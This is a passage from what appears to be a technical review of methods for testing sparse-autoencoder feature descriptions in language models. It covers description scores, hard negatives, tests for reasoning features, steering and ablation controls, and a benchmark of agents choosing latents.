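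$$F = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If the share rises from 10% to 55%, F is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. Because F is calculated from the best of several factors, chance alone can raise it. If the property appears in 10% of all continuations regardless of the factor, and the seven shares vary independently, F will still average about 0.06.

### How the measures come apart

One feature that Puri and colleagues examined responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with two wins under her belt". Its automatically generated description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because a language model asked for texts about belts writes about things like leather and buckles.

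The way the researchers sample natural text probably explains this. The 50 most activating sentences contain the idiom, and a rater will agree that they mention a belt. Sentences about ordinary belts would count against the description, but they are rare and don't activate the feature, so they seldom get into the sample. If one sentence in 10,000 mentions an ordinary belt, a sample of 450 random sentences has only about a 4% chance of including one. Responsiveness and purity are therefore weak tests for descriptions that are too broad.

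Another feature responds strongly to the word "each", but also to many unrelated words. This lowers the description's clarity, because ordinary sentences often activate the feature as strongly as sentences written to contain "each". It also lowers purity, because many of the feature's strongest activations have nothing to do with the word. A researcher could fix the "belt" description by adding the rest of the idiom, but no short description will cover the "each" feature, because it has several meanings.

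Faithfulness scores can diverge from scores on the other three criteria. Puri and colleagues tried describing latents by the output words they promote most directly, ignoring the inputs. These descriptions had higher average faithfulness than descriptions based on activating text (0.29 against 0.21), but lower clarity (0.38 against 0.57). The researchers also skip the steering test when clarity or responsiveness is below 0.5, so they may never run it on a latent with an imprecise description.

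Simulation scoring, an older measure, gives each description one score instead of several. A language model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Puri and colleagues took 1,000 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose descriptions already had simulation scores. The top tenth by that score had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity.

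One neuron, for example, had a description about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna", with a simulation score of 0.77. The neuron does respond to such names, but it also responds to the word "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in computer code, and its purity was close to zero. The researchers add that the model that wrote these descriptions had been fine-tuned on descriptions with good simulation scores, so its training rewarded a score that does not detect this fault.

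A low score can have causes other than a flaw in the latent. Average clarity fell from 0.57 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents to 0.46 for one of 65,536. Puri and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, so descriptions have to be more exact. Other low scores came from how the researchers prepared the data. Splitting the corpus into sentences removed the line breaks, and the description generator then produced unrelated descriptions for latents that respond to line breaks.

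### Checking the measures themselves

A measure of descriptions should give bad scores to plainly bad descriptions, and a few artificial cases can test this. One is a latent that never fires, where every comparison between activations is a tie at zero. Puri and colleagues' published formula for the Gini coefficient counts only outright wins, so P is 0 and G is |0 − 1| = 1, a perfect score. Counting ties as half a win gives the correct score of 0.

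The absolute value causes a similar problem. Puri and colleagues use it because a neuron can signal a property with a strongly negative activation. But a latent that fires on everything except Arabic text would also get a perfect responsiveness score for the description "Arabic text". Its purity would be very low, so requiring good scores on both measures rules out that description.

Purity has the opposite weakness and can be high simply because the property is common. If the description is "a grammatical sentence" and 450 of the 500 rated sentences fit it, average precision will be about 0.9 even if the latent fires at random. Responsiveness would be about 0, which would expose the problem. For a property found in only 10 of the 500 sentences, random firing would give a purity of around 0.02. A purity threshold therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how common the property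 was in the sample.

These measures also depend on the rater. GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the property and on 79% of those it rated as clearly having it. The texts rated as lacking the property were about 12 times as common, so even a small rate of false positives among them would noticeably change the set of texts rated as having it.

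### Hard negatives and boundary prompts

Ordinary sentences are easy negatives, so a description that is too narrow can still score well. Suppose a latent fires on every restaurant review, favourable or not, and its description is "favourable restaurant reviews". If one ordinary sentence in 1,000 comes from a restaurant review, the latent will activate more strongly on favourable reviews than on nearly all the controls, giving a clarity of about 0.999. Unfavourable restaurant reviews would refute the description, but a random sample will contain hardly any.

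Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, therefore have a language model write such hard negatives on purpose. From each description it writes a set P of prompts that should activate the latent and a set B of *boundary prompts*, which are close in meaning but fall outside the description. With an activation threshold τ, the two measures are

$$\text{Act} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\mathbf{1}[f(x) > \tau], \qquad \text{Bnd} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\mathbf{1}[f(x) \le \tau]$$

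Act is the share of positive prompts on which the latent fires, and Bnd is the share of boundary prompts on which it doesn't. Liu and colleagues take Bnd from Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi's *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025).

A description passes only if both shares are at least 0.8. Liu and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the two, which can be above 0.8 even when one share is below it. For example, a latent that fires on all the positive prompts but also on 30% of the boundary prompts has shares of 1 and 0.7. It fails the boundary criterion, but its harmonic mean is 2 × 1 × 0.7/1.7, or 0.82.

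The description "belt" would fail the activation test, because the latent ignores ordinary belts. "The idiom *under someone's belt*" should pass both tests, and sentences about leather belts would then serve as boundary prompts. The boundary prompts therefore change with the description, and if the language model writes easy ones, any description will look good. The threshold τ also changes from one description to the next. Liu and colleagues use these scores to revise descriptions over up to ten rounds, so their final average of 91.4% partly reflects selection for a high score.

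### When one description fits several latents

A description can pass all these tests and still fit more than one latent. For one configuration, Ma and colleagues publish a language model's descriptions of 20 of their candidate reasoning features. The model described latents 13167 and 4010 both as detectors of the phrase "First, I need to" that fire on the word "I" within it. Eight of the 20 descriptions mention "I need to" in some form.

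This is a *descriptive collision*. Texts written from one latent's description would probably activate the other too, so each latent would pass a test of the other's description. To check for collisions, a researcher can run each latent's test texts through the whole dictionary and see which other latents respond as strongly. A description that fits many latents may be correct for each, but it can't support the claim that one particular latent is *the* feature for a property. Boggust and colleagues note that free-form English makes redundant features hard to identify. Their formal language helps because similar latents tend to get similar descriptions.

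### Inserting cue words

Reasoning is a harder property to test than the presence of a word, because written reasoning comes with its own vocabulary. A latent that fires on "therefore" or "let us consider" will separate worked solutions from ordinary text very well. Ma and colleagues call a latent a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets all of three criteria:

- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
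- It does not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- Its activation stays stable when someone rewrites the text in another style but keeps the reasoning.

The study covered 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, dataset and selection score. The reasoning texts came from worked solutions to mathematics problems and step-by-step answers to general questions, and the other texts came from a general corpus. In each configuration, the candidates for the first criterion were generally the top 100 latents by Cohen's d.

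To test the second criterion, they found the tokens, and the sequences of two or three tokens, on which each latent had the highest average activation. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary texts of up to 64 tokens and compared the activations with those on 500 unchanged ordinary texts. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as placing three at the start, spreading them through the text, or using them to replace random words. They classified each latent using the method that had the largest effect, again measured by Cohen's d. The table pools the 14 main configurations and shows one run on a smaller model for comparison.

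| Class | Effect of inserted tokens | Main configurations | Gemma-2-2B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d at least 0.8 | 44% | 2% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 18% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 36% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 44% |

The first three classes together make up 45% to 90% of the candidates in the main configurations and 43% to 96% in the additional runs. Picking the best of eight methods did not create these effects by chance. With 500 texts on each side, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so even the smallest effect that counts is about three standard errors from zero.

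These percentages still combine strong and weak effects. A d of 0.8 is strong evidence that a latent responds to particular words. A d of 0.2 means that the words raise its activation slightly, and the latent could still respond much more to actual reasoning. In Gemma-2-2B, most of the latents that responded to inserted tokens did so only weakly. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the candidates' mean activation was 550 on text with inserted tokens and 558 on reasoning text, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity. But the medians differed substantially, at 69 on text with inserted tokens and 144 on reasoning text.

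The candidates also varied with the dataset. For the same model and layer, the top 100 latents on the mathematics solutions and the top 100 on the general answers shared between 11 and 32 latents. A latent for reasoning in general should appear in both lists.

### Why sparsity may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why an autoencoder might find the cue words and miss the reasoning. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

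$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction v₁ stands for a cue that is the same in every reasoning text, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies between texts, such as the wording and the division into steps. g is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, and its expected squared length is 1. All k directions are orthogonal to each other.

They then give the autoencoder a perfect dictionary that contains exactly these directions. It chooses coefficients z to minimise the usual loss, with an absolute-value penalty of weight λ. Because the directions are at right angles, it can solve for each coefficient separately. The solution moves each coordinate of h towards zero by λ/2 and sets it to exactly zero if its size is less than λ/2. The cue's coefficient is therefore a − λ/2 whenever a is larger than λ/2. For the varied part, the theorem gives an upper bound:

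$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Suppose a = b = 1, λ = 0.5, and the varied part has 100 directions. The cue has a coordinate of 1 and gets a coefficient of 0.75. The varied part has the same expected squared length as the cue, but its coordinates are typically around 0.1 in size, and the penalty removes anything under 0.25. The code keeps about 0.24% of the varied part's squared length, according to the exact expression in the proof, and the bound is 1.4%. If the varied part had only 4 directions, the code would keep 42%.

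The researchers prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Here the loss occurs because the varied part is spread thinly over many directions. This differs from feature absorption, in which a specialised latent fires in place of a broader one.

The theorem's most important assumption about reasoning is that the cue has a stable direction and the rest of the reasoning has none. If a model had one stable direction for, say, checking an earlier step, the same mathematics would predict that the autoencoder keeps it. The theorem also assumes a fixed dictionary, whereas a real autoencoder learns its directions from data and could learn one for a combination that recurs. Ma and colleagues call the theory motivational. It describes how the method could miss reasoning, and the experiments have to show whether something like this happens.

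### Searching for counterexamples

The 14 main configurations left 364 context-dependent candidates, which inserted words did not explain. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 from each configuration, 248 in all, and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. For each latent, the language model received the top tokens and several strongly activating texts, and proposed what the latent might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of text in each round:

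- five texts without reasoning that fit the proposed pattern, as possible false positives
- five paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning texts, as possible false negatives

A text without reasoning counted as a false positive only if it activated the latent at more than 50% of the latent's maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative only if it activated the latent at less than 5% of that maximum. If the maximum was 100, a paraphrase that reduced the activation from 100 to 20 did not count, although many people would consider that a failure of stability. The search stopped once it had found three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then gave a verdict based on all the evidence.

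It classified none of the 248 latents as genuine features, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also found no genuine features among another 126 latents from the additional configurations.

Some of the published counterexamples are convincing. Latent 4010 fired on a text that began with a need to wipe the table and then discussed crumbs and paper towels, but it did not fire on a paraphrase that added 2 to 7 to find how many marbles Olivia has. This pattern fits a detector of the phrase "First, I need to" much better than it fits a reasoning feature.

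Other counterexamples depend on a questionable idea of reasoning. One, presented as text without reasoning, describes someone working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes, which looks like practical reasoning. Another, presented as a paraphrase of a reasoning text, only states that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what users want. It contains no reasoning, so the latent correctly did not fire. The same language model proposed the pattern, wrote the counterexamples and judged the result, and Ma and colleagues do not report having people check its verdicts.

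The search also gave each latent many chances to fail. Over ten rounds, Gemini could write 50 texts of each kind, and only three of each had to be counterexamples. If a good but imperfect latent failed on 10% of texts, independently each time, the full search would find enough counterexamples of both kinds 79% of the time. A rule based on the failure rate would be fairer than one based on the number of failures.

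In practice, though, the search rarely took that long. In the appendix, which covers 153 latents rather than the main text's 248, three-quarters of the searches finished within two rounds. If a feature failed on 10% of attempts, its search would finish that quickly only about 0.5% of the time. For three-quarters to finish that quickly, features would have to fail on more than 40% of attempts. Most of these latents therefore seem to have failed often, at least by Gemini's standard for what counts as reasoning.

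Testing a feature already known to be genuine would show whether that standard is reasonable, but the appendices report no such test. Without this positive control, a result of zero out of 248 could mean either that none of the latents represents reasoning or that no feature could pass. The choice of candidates also limits what the result shows. The appendix describes the texts as truncated to 64 tokens, and phrases like "First, I need to" are most common at the start of a worked solution, so a latent that represents noticing a mistake halfway through a proof might never have become a candidate.

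There is good evidence that particular latents, such as 4010, do not represent reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the dictionaries contain no latent that does. Ma and colleagues say that models may still represent reasoning across many features or in a nonlinear form.

### Steering the reasoning candidates

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three top-ranked candidate latents from one layer, adding each at twice its maximum activation. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

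| Accuracy on | No steering | Latent 1053 | Latent 0 | Latent 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The abstract reports "minimal changes", and the results section reports minimal changes or degradations. That understates the result for two of the three latents on GPQA, where accuracy fell by 24 and 18 percentage points. The AIME figures are less informative because a single problem changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

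The fall doesn't show that these latents represent reasoning either. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and both steered scores are below that. The model may have stopped producing usable answers, which strong steering in almost any direction might cause. Ma and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same size. They also caution that steering is a poor test of their hypothesis, because amplifying a latent for the word "wait" could change how a model works through a problem even if the latent represents only the word.

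A latent's effects may differ in meaning from its inputs. Liu and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on words about cats and, when amplified, promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". The input and effect descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the latents for which they had reliable descriptions of both.

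## Testing what a feature does

A latent's effects can differ from what its activations suggest, so claims about what a feature does need their own criteria, usually necessity, sufficiency and selectivity. An experiment measures these only for a particular edit, set of inputs and output.

### Necessity, sufficiency and selectivity

To test the hypothesis that a certain latent carries sentiment, one could use minimal pairs as inputs, such as "The soup was delicious" and "The soup was disgusting", each followed by "Overall, the meal was". The output measure F could be the log-probability of "good" as the next word minus that of "bad".

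Write X₊ for the favourable texts and X₋ for the unfavourable ones, d for the latent's decoder direction and z for its activation. Necessity is how much F falls when the researcher removes the latent's contribution from favourable texts. Sufficiency is how much F rises when the researcher gives the latent, on an unfavourable text, the activation z⁺ that it has on the favourable twin:

$$N = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_+}\left[F(h) - F(h - z d)\right], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_-}\left[F(h + (z^+ - z)\,d) - F(h)\right]$$

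Suppose F averages 2 on the favourable texts and −2 on the unfavourable ones, a gap of 4. If removing the latent lowers F from 2 to 1, then N is 1, a quarter of the gap. If inserting it raises F from −2 to 1, then S is 3, three-quarters of the gap. Both results can hold because other latents may also carry sentiment and keep F from falling further when this one is removed.

Selectivity concerns everything else the model does. The researcher makes the same edits and checks that other outputs stay within a margin fixed beforehand.

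| Criterion | Edit | Inputs | Output measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the latent's contribution | Texts with the property | Target behaviour, which should weaken |
| Sufficiency | Give the latent a value it has on texts with the property | Matching texts without it | Target behaviour, which should appear |
| Selectivity | Either of these edits | The same texts and unrelated tasks | Other behaviour, which should hardly change |

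Steering is usually a loose test of sufficiency. For example, FADE's faithfulness measure tests whether steering at any of several strengths makes the model write about the property, and some of those strengths may be far outside the latent's normal range.

### Making one edit

To test necessity on one favourable text, the researcher runs the model up to the chosen layer and records the activations h. The encoder turns these into coefficients z, and the sentiment latent might have an activation of 4 at "delicious". The researcher copies the coefficients, changes that one value to 0, and calls the new list z′. The decoder then converts the change back into activations:

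$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

The model continues from h′ through its remaining layers, and the researcher compares the new value of F with the old one.

Replacing h with b + Dz′, the autoencoder's reconstruction after the edit, also deletes the reconstruction error e. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the measured effect then combines the effects of the edit and of losing e.

A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose h is (3, 1, 0.5), where latent A contributes (3, 0, 0), latent B contributes (0, 1, 0), and the error is (0, 0, 0.5). Let the output be the first entry plus twice the third, which is 4. Removing B correctly gives (3, 0, 0.5) and leaves the output at 4, so B has no effect. The shortcut also drops the error, which gives (3, 0, 0) and an output of 3. B then looks necessary, as would any other irrelevant latent, because the whole drop comes from the missing error.

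The problem shows up even in a *null edit*, where z′ equals z. The correct formula returns h exactly, but the shortcut lowers the output to 3. Subtracting the null edit's effect would correct the result here, but only because the output is linear. In a real model, the missing error may change how later layers respond to the edit.

The error can also be much larger at the tokens that matter than on average. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, trained autoencoders on three language models that they had fine-tuned on invented medical notes containing patients' personal details. Every autoencoder explained over 98.8% of the variance on held-out text. In layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the error averaged 10% of the activation's length over all tokens but 39% over the tokens of the personal details. In layer 8, it averaged 5% and 2%. Dropping the error in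 an experiment would therefore do far more unintended damage in layer 24 than in layer 8, and a researcher might mistake this for a difference between the latents.

Keeping the error may preserve some information about the property, so the model can still have that information after the edit. Even with the error kept, the edited activations may be unlike any the model normally produces.

Researchers also need to define steering strength precisely. Doubling a decoder direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, one unit of activation may not be the same edit in two dictionaries. Some studies add a fixed vector at every token. Others add a multiple of the latent's current contribution, which does nothing where the latent is inactive. Under this second rule, a multiple of −1 is ablation, and the −2 that Lee and colleagues use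 reverses the contribution. Researchers tend to call all of these edits "suppression", but only ablation measures necessity as defined above.

### Controls for a single edit

If ablating the sentiment latent lowers F, any edit of that size might have done the same. The first control is therefore an edit in a random direction, scaled at each token to the length of the real edit. One weakness of this control is that in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 0.016. A random edit may therefore barely change the activations along the directions the model uses. A stricter control uses the decoder directions of other latents in the same dictionary, scaled in the same way.

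Zero can be an unnatural value for a latent, especially one that is active on nearly every text. The researcher can instead replace the activation with the latent's value on another text, such as "The soup was disgusting". If setting the latent to zero has a large effect and replacing its value has none, the model may depend on the latent being active without using it to distinguish praise from complaint.

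Off-target measurements test whether the edit damages the model in general. For a sentiment latent, these might include arithmetic, factual questions, and the grammar of the continuation. Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that a failure on these measurements can weaken the claim that the latent is specific to its target without weakening the claim that it affects the target, as when a latent affects both sentiment and arithmetic.

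Lee and colleagues show how much these controls can change a conclusion. They tested whether suppressing a latent targets the personal details that a model has memorised, as earlier work had inferred from a fall in their log-probability. They studied 36 cases, covering three models, three layers in each, and four kinds of detail (name, patient ID, phone number and email address). In each case, they chose the latent whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the true details on ten examples, then tested it on 50 others, each in nine formats.

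A case passed only if it met four criteria. The average log-probability of the true tokens had to fall by at least 0.3, which multiplies a typical token's probability by about 0.74. The true tokens also had to move down the model's ranking of possible next tokens, by a total of at least 1 when the ranks are expressed as base-2 logarithms. And each of these effects had to be at least five times as large as the effect of random directions of matched size. (Lee and colleagues call this ratio selectivity, but it compares two edits, not two behaviours.)

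Of the 36 cases, 17 passed when judged by log-probability alone, and one passed all four criteria. Adding the ranking criterion, a second measure of the same effect, removed only three of the 17. Adding a control, the comparison with random directions, removed 13 of the remaining 14.

Four of the cases involving names show the possible outcomes. The effects are changes in log-probability, and MedQA is a set of four-option medical exam questions.

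| Case | Selected latent | Random direction | Other latents with a stronger effect | MedQA accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | 0 of 20 | 45.5%, 46.5% |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | 14 of 20 | not measured |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | 2 of 20 | 57.0%, 23.5% |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.81 | −7.52 | 20 of 20 | 60.5%, 34.5% |

The latent in Llama's layer 8 had the largest effect of the four and beat the random directions, but most other latents in its dictionary had a larger effect when the edit was the same size. The Qwen latent beat 18 of the 20 other latents, but the edit reduced the model's MedQA accuracy to chance. In the Gemma case, every other latent suppressed the names more than the selected one did, which shows that the edit was large enough for almost any direction to suppress them. It doesn't show that the other latents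 carry names, because they may never naturally contribute as much as this test gave them.

The one success, in Llama's layer 16, is specific but modest. A fall of 1.06 in log-probability leaves a typical token with about 35% of its former probability. This does not guarantee privacy, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that it does. The exam scores might be unchanged only because the latent does not activate on exam questions, but that is enough to support a claim of selectivity.

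Another problem was that the same latent ranked first for all four kinds of detail in three of the nine combinations of model and layer. In Llama's layer 8, its activation differed by at most 5% between kinds, but the edit affected names about 2.3 times as much as the other kinds. Someone who tested it only on names might have called it the name feature.

Lee and colleagues also tried selecting latents by how often they fire just before the personal details. They report that 146 of 150 such latents were indistinguishable from a random direction, but the test could miss a substantial effect. The test compares how much of the total effect of having the detail in the text remains after editing the latent and after editing a random direction. If the total effect is 2.5 and a latent accounts for 1, then 1.5 remains after editing the latent, against about 2.5 after a harmless random edit. The ratio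 is 0.6, and they count anything between 0.5 and 2 as indistinguishable, so a latent responsible for 40% of the effect would be classed as indistinguishable from a random direction.

### Edits that open an unused route

Even a well-controlled edit can succeed for the wrong reason, as the three-coordinate model introduced earlier shows. Lamsiyah and colleagues based this model on an argument by Makelov and colleagues (2024). A's state is (2, 0, 1), B's is (0, 0, 0), and the output is the sum of the last two coordinates. The first coordinate is *disconnected* from the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but is zero on both inputs. We can also use the model to calculate when such an edit succeeds.

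Now copy A's component along the direction (cos θ, sin θ, 0) into B. The difference between A and B along this direction is 2 cos θ. The edit writes a share sin θ of that into the dormant coordinate, so B's output becomes

$$2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta = \sin 2\theta$$

The edit has no effect if θ is 0° or 90°. At 0° the direction is purely disconnected. At 90° it is purely dormant, and the inputs don't differ along it, so there is nothing to copy. At 45°, the case described earlier, the output is 1, the same as A's. The edit works only because the direction combines a coordinate that holds the information with one that can affect the output.

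The usual controls don't detect this, because a random direction of the same size would generally do worse and the copied component has a value that occurs naturally on A. The researcher can detect the problem from the state the edit produces, (1, 1, 0), because the dormant coordinate is 0 on both real inputs. The two parts of the direction each have an effect of 0 when tested separately, but copying the third coordinate alone gives the full effect of 1.

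In a language model, almost every direction has some effect on later layers, so it is harder to separate the active part of a direction from the inactive part. A researcher can still estimate which part affects later layers, copy only that part, and see whether the original effect remains. If it doesn't, the direction may still be useful for controlling the output, but the experiment doesn't support the claim that the model itself uses it.

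### Features that look dispensable

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a feature that the model uses. Suppose two latents both encode sentiment, each with an activation of 1, and the output is the larger of the two. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each has a necessity of zero, but removing both lowers the output to 0. This overlap is called *redundancy*. In *compensation*, a later part of the model responds to the removal by contributing more. Redundancy may explain why removing the sentiment neuron barely reduced the performance of the classifier that Donnelly and Roegiest studied.

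A low necessity score is therefore weak evidence that a latent is irrelevant, and the natural next step is to remove several latents together. Researchers have to choose which combinations to test, because 100 candidates make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A joint edit is also larger than a single edit, so it needs another control.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran such a test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model that tends to answer personal questions in philosophical vocabulary. They arranged their experiments in a grid, with single latents, groups of latents and random directions as rows and steering strengths as columns. They picked three latents that fired more on this philosophical text than on ordinary answers, and whose strongest examples suggested, respectively, the philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder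 at the cosmos.

With any one of the three latents subtracted at strength 500, the model could still do ordinary tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. Subtracting all three at the same strength sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but with placeholder codes instead of content. The researchers concluded that the other two latents can substitute for any one, but that the model needs the three jointly to fill its answers with content.

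At the same strength, however, the joint edit is larger. The length of the sum of three unit vectors depends on the cosines between them, here −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110:

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

The joint edit at 500 therefore has a length of about 955, so the fair comparison is with single edits at about 1,000. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made that comparison and also tested 50 random directions at the same strength. The joint, single and random edits all lengthened the activations by a similar factor and turned them through the same angle (a cosine of 0.64 with the originals).

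| Edit | Activation length, after ÷ before | Answers with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Three latents together, strength 500 | 1.50 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy latent alone, strength 1,000 | 1.57 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Random directions, strength 1,000 | 1.58 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |

They also tried five other triples of latents that fire on ordinary tasks, matched for the length of their sum. None of the resulting 360 answers contained placeholders, so neither the length of the sum nor the number of latents alone explains the placeholders.

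It is unclear how much this result shows about necessity. Most answers under the joint edit had no placeholders, and the 95% confidence intervals for the joint and single edits overlap slightly. The rule for detecting placeholders includes "Vc." followed by a number, a string from the joint edit's own output, so it is better at detecting that failure than others. All five comparison triples did more damage than the original three on the standard check for broken text, which detects loops and very short answers.

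The edit also subtracted a fixed vector at every token, rather than removing only what the latents contributed there. Latents chosen for philosophical text presumably contribute little in recipes, so the subtraction pushes them far below their usual values. That can break a recipe even if the model never uses those latents to write one.

A repeat of the experiment on Gemma-2-2B gave a larger difference, but it amplified the latents. Adding three latents together broke 58.3% of answers to ordinary tasks, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same length, this time counted with the standard check. This is good evidence that the particular combination of directions matters. Showing that the latents are jointly necessary would require ablating them together, which subtracts only what they actually contribute on each text.

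### Strength, layer and context

The same grid shows that results from a single steering strength can mislead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the strength of the disclaimer latent on questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted how many answers contained a disclaimer.

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

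Amplifying a disclaimer feature shouldn't remove disclaimers, but amplifying this one did. At +500 the model often switched to contemplative writing about the nature of thought, which suggests that the direction controls something other than disclaimers. A researcher who tested only −1,000 would have missed this and confirmed the label.

But part of the fall came from damaged text. At strength +500, only 12 of 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 at strength 0. The standard check found no broken text at +500. If the researchers had relied on it, they would have counted repetitive text as a coherent change of voice.

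The result was cleaner on Gemma. Subtracting its own disclaimer latent at strength 200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. The steered answers were about as varied as normal ones. A search through the 50 top-ranked latents on Qwen found no further coherent switch in voice, but this doesn't show that such switches are rare. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen explain that the strengths that change Qwen's voice already make its text repetitive.

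Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested interventions at different layers and in different contexts, as well as at different strengths. They used public autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1-8B. A coffee latent in layer 18 behaved much as its description predicts. When they tripled its contribution, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they reversed its contribution, the model completed a sentence about a Swedish breakfast product from Brazil with "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee".

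Other latents needed very different settings. The researchers used a coefficient of 2 for coffee, 10 for a latent described as regret and mourning, and 15 for one described as hypothetical statements. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often had little effect. A steering test may therefore fail because of the layer or strength chosen, even if the hypothesis is true. But trying many settings until one works gives a false hypothesis many chances to pass.

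Another kind of failure occurred when a description covered only some of the contexts in which a latent fired. One latent, described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also fired on photographic exposure, and suppressing it removed mentions of exposure from a text about photography. A latent in layer 29, described as references to coffee, also fired on the letters "coff" in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". In both examples, the latent's effect matched its activations, but the description was wrong. A steering test that used only prompts about coffee would have missed the effect on "coffin".

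These individual examples show that such failures occur, but not how common they are. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They also point out that Anthropic's finding that steering within a certain range hardly affects a model's general test scores can't show that the features work, because a feature with no effect on anything would also leave the scores unchanged.

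### How often firing and effect agree

A latent's inputs and effects often don't match, so a researcher can't reliably test one and infer the other. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored the two separately. The *input score* is high for latents that capture patterns in the text the model reads, and the *output score* is high for latents with an understandable effect on the text it writes. Few latents scored high on both. Discarding latents with low output scores improved steering by a factor of two to three and made it competitive with supervised methods.

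The size of that gain depends on the experiment. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) applied the output score to three language models, which raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.233 on one, from 0.171 to 0.292 on another, and from 0.142 to 0.255 on the third. Each score rose by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.8. Selecting latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token worked even better.

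*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured firing and effect for latents chosen to match a named concept. The researchers gave ten AI agents (language models that can run experiments) 20 concepts, such as Portuguese or job postings, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents for Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the agents wrote their own test texts and submitted one latent. The researchers compared the submitted latent with a reference latent taken from Neuronpedia's public presets or chosen by experts.

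The separation score is 100 if the latent fires more strongly on every text with the concept than on every control text, including hard negatives such as an English text about Portuguese. It is 0 at chance. For steering, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 4 how much the concept appeared in the model's answers. The steering score subtracts the better of two controls, the unsteered model and a random direction of the same length:

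$$\text{Steering} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{T_{\text{latent}} - \max(T_{\text{unsteered}},\ T_{\text{random}})}{4}\right)$$

The reference latents averaged 98.9 on separation and 57.8 on steering. The best average for any agent was 92.9 on separation and 31.5 on steering. Although the reference latents recognised concepts almost perfectly, steering with them raised a concept's presence by an average of only 2.3 points out of 4. No agent's choices raised it by more than 1.3 points on average.

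The two scores use different scales, so 58 and 99 can't be compared directly. A steering score of 100 would require every answer, even to an arithmetic question, to go from no trace of the concept to the highest rating. The gap between the agents and the reference latents may also reflect how the researchers set the steering strength. They chose it for each alternative latent to limit broken output, but used a fixed setting for the reference latents.

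Tan and colleagues illustrate the gap with Portuguese, but that case is less clear than the averages because the latents that failed to steer mostly failed to detect Portuguese too. GPT-5.6 Sol's latent scored 100 on separation and 89 on steering, slightly above the reference latent's steering score of 85. Claude Opus 4.8's scored 92 and 84. Claude Opus 5's latent had no steering effect, but it also scored only 42 on separation. Three other agents' latents also had no steering effect in the published examples, and all three fired on an English control but not on a Portuguese test sentence.

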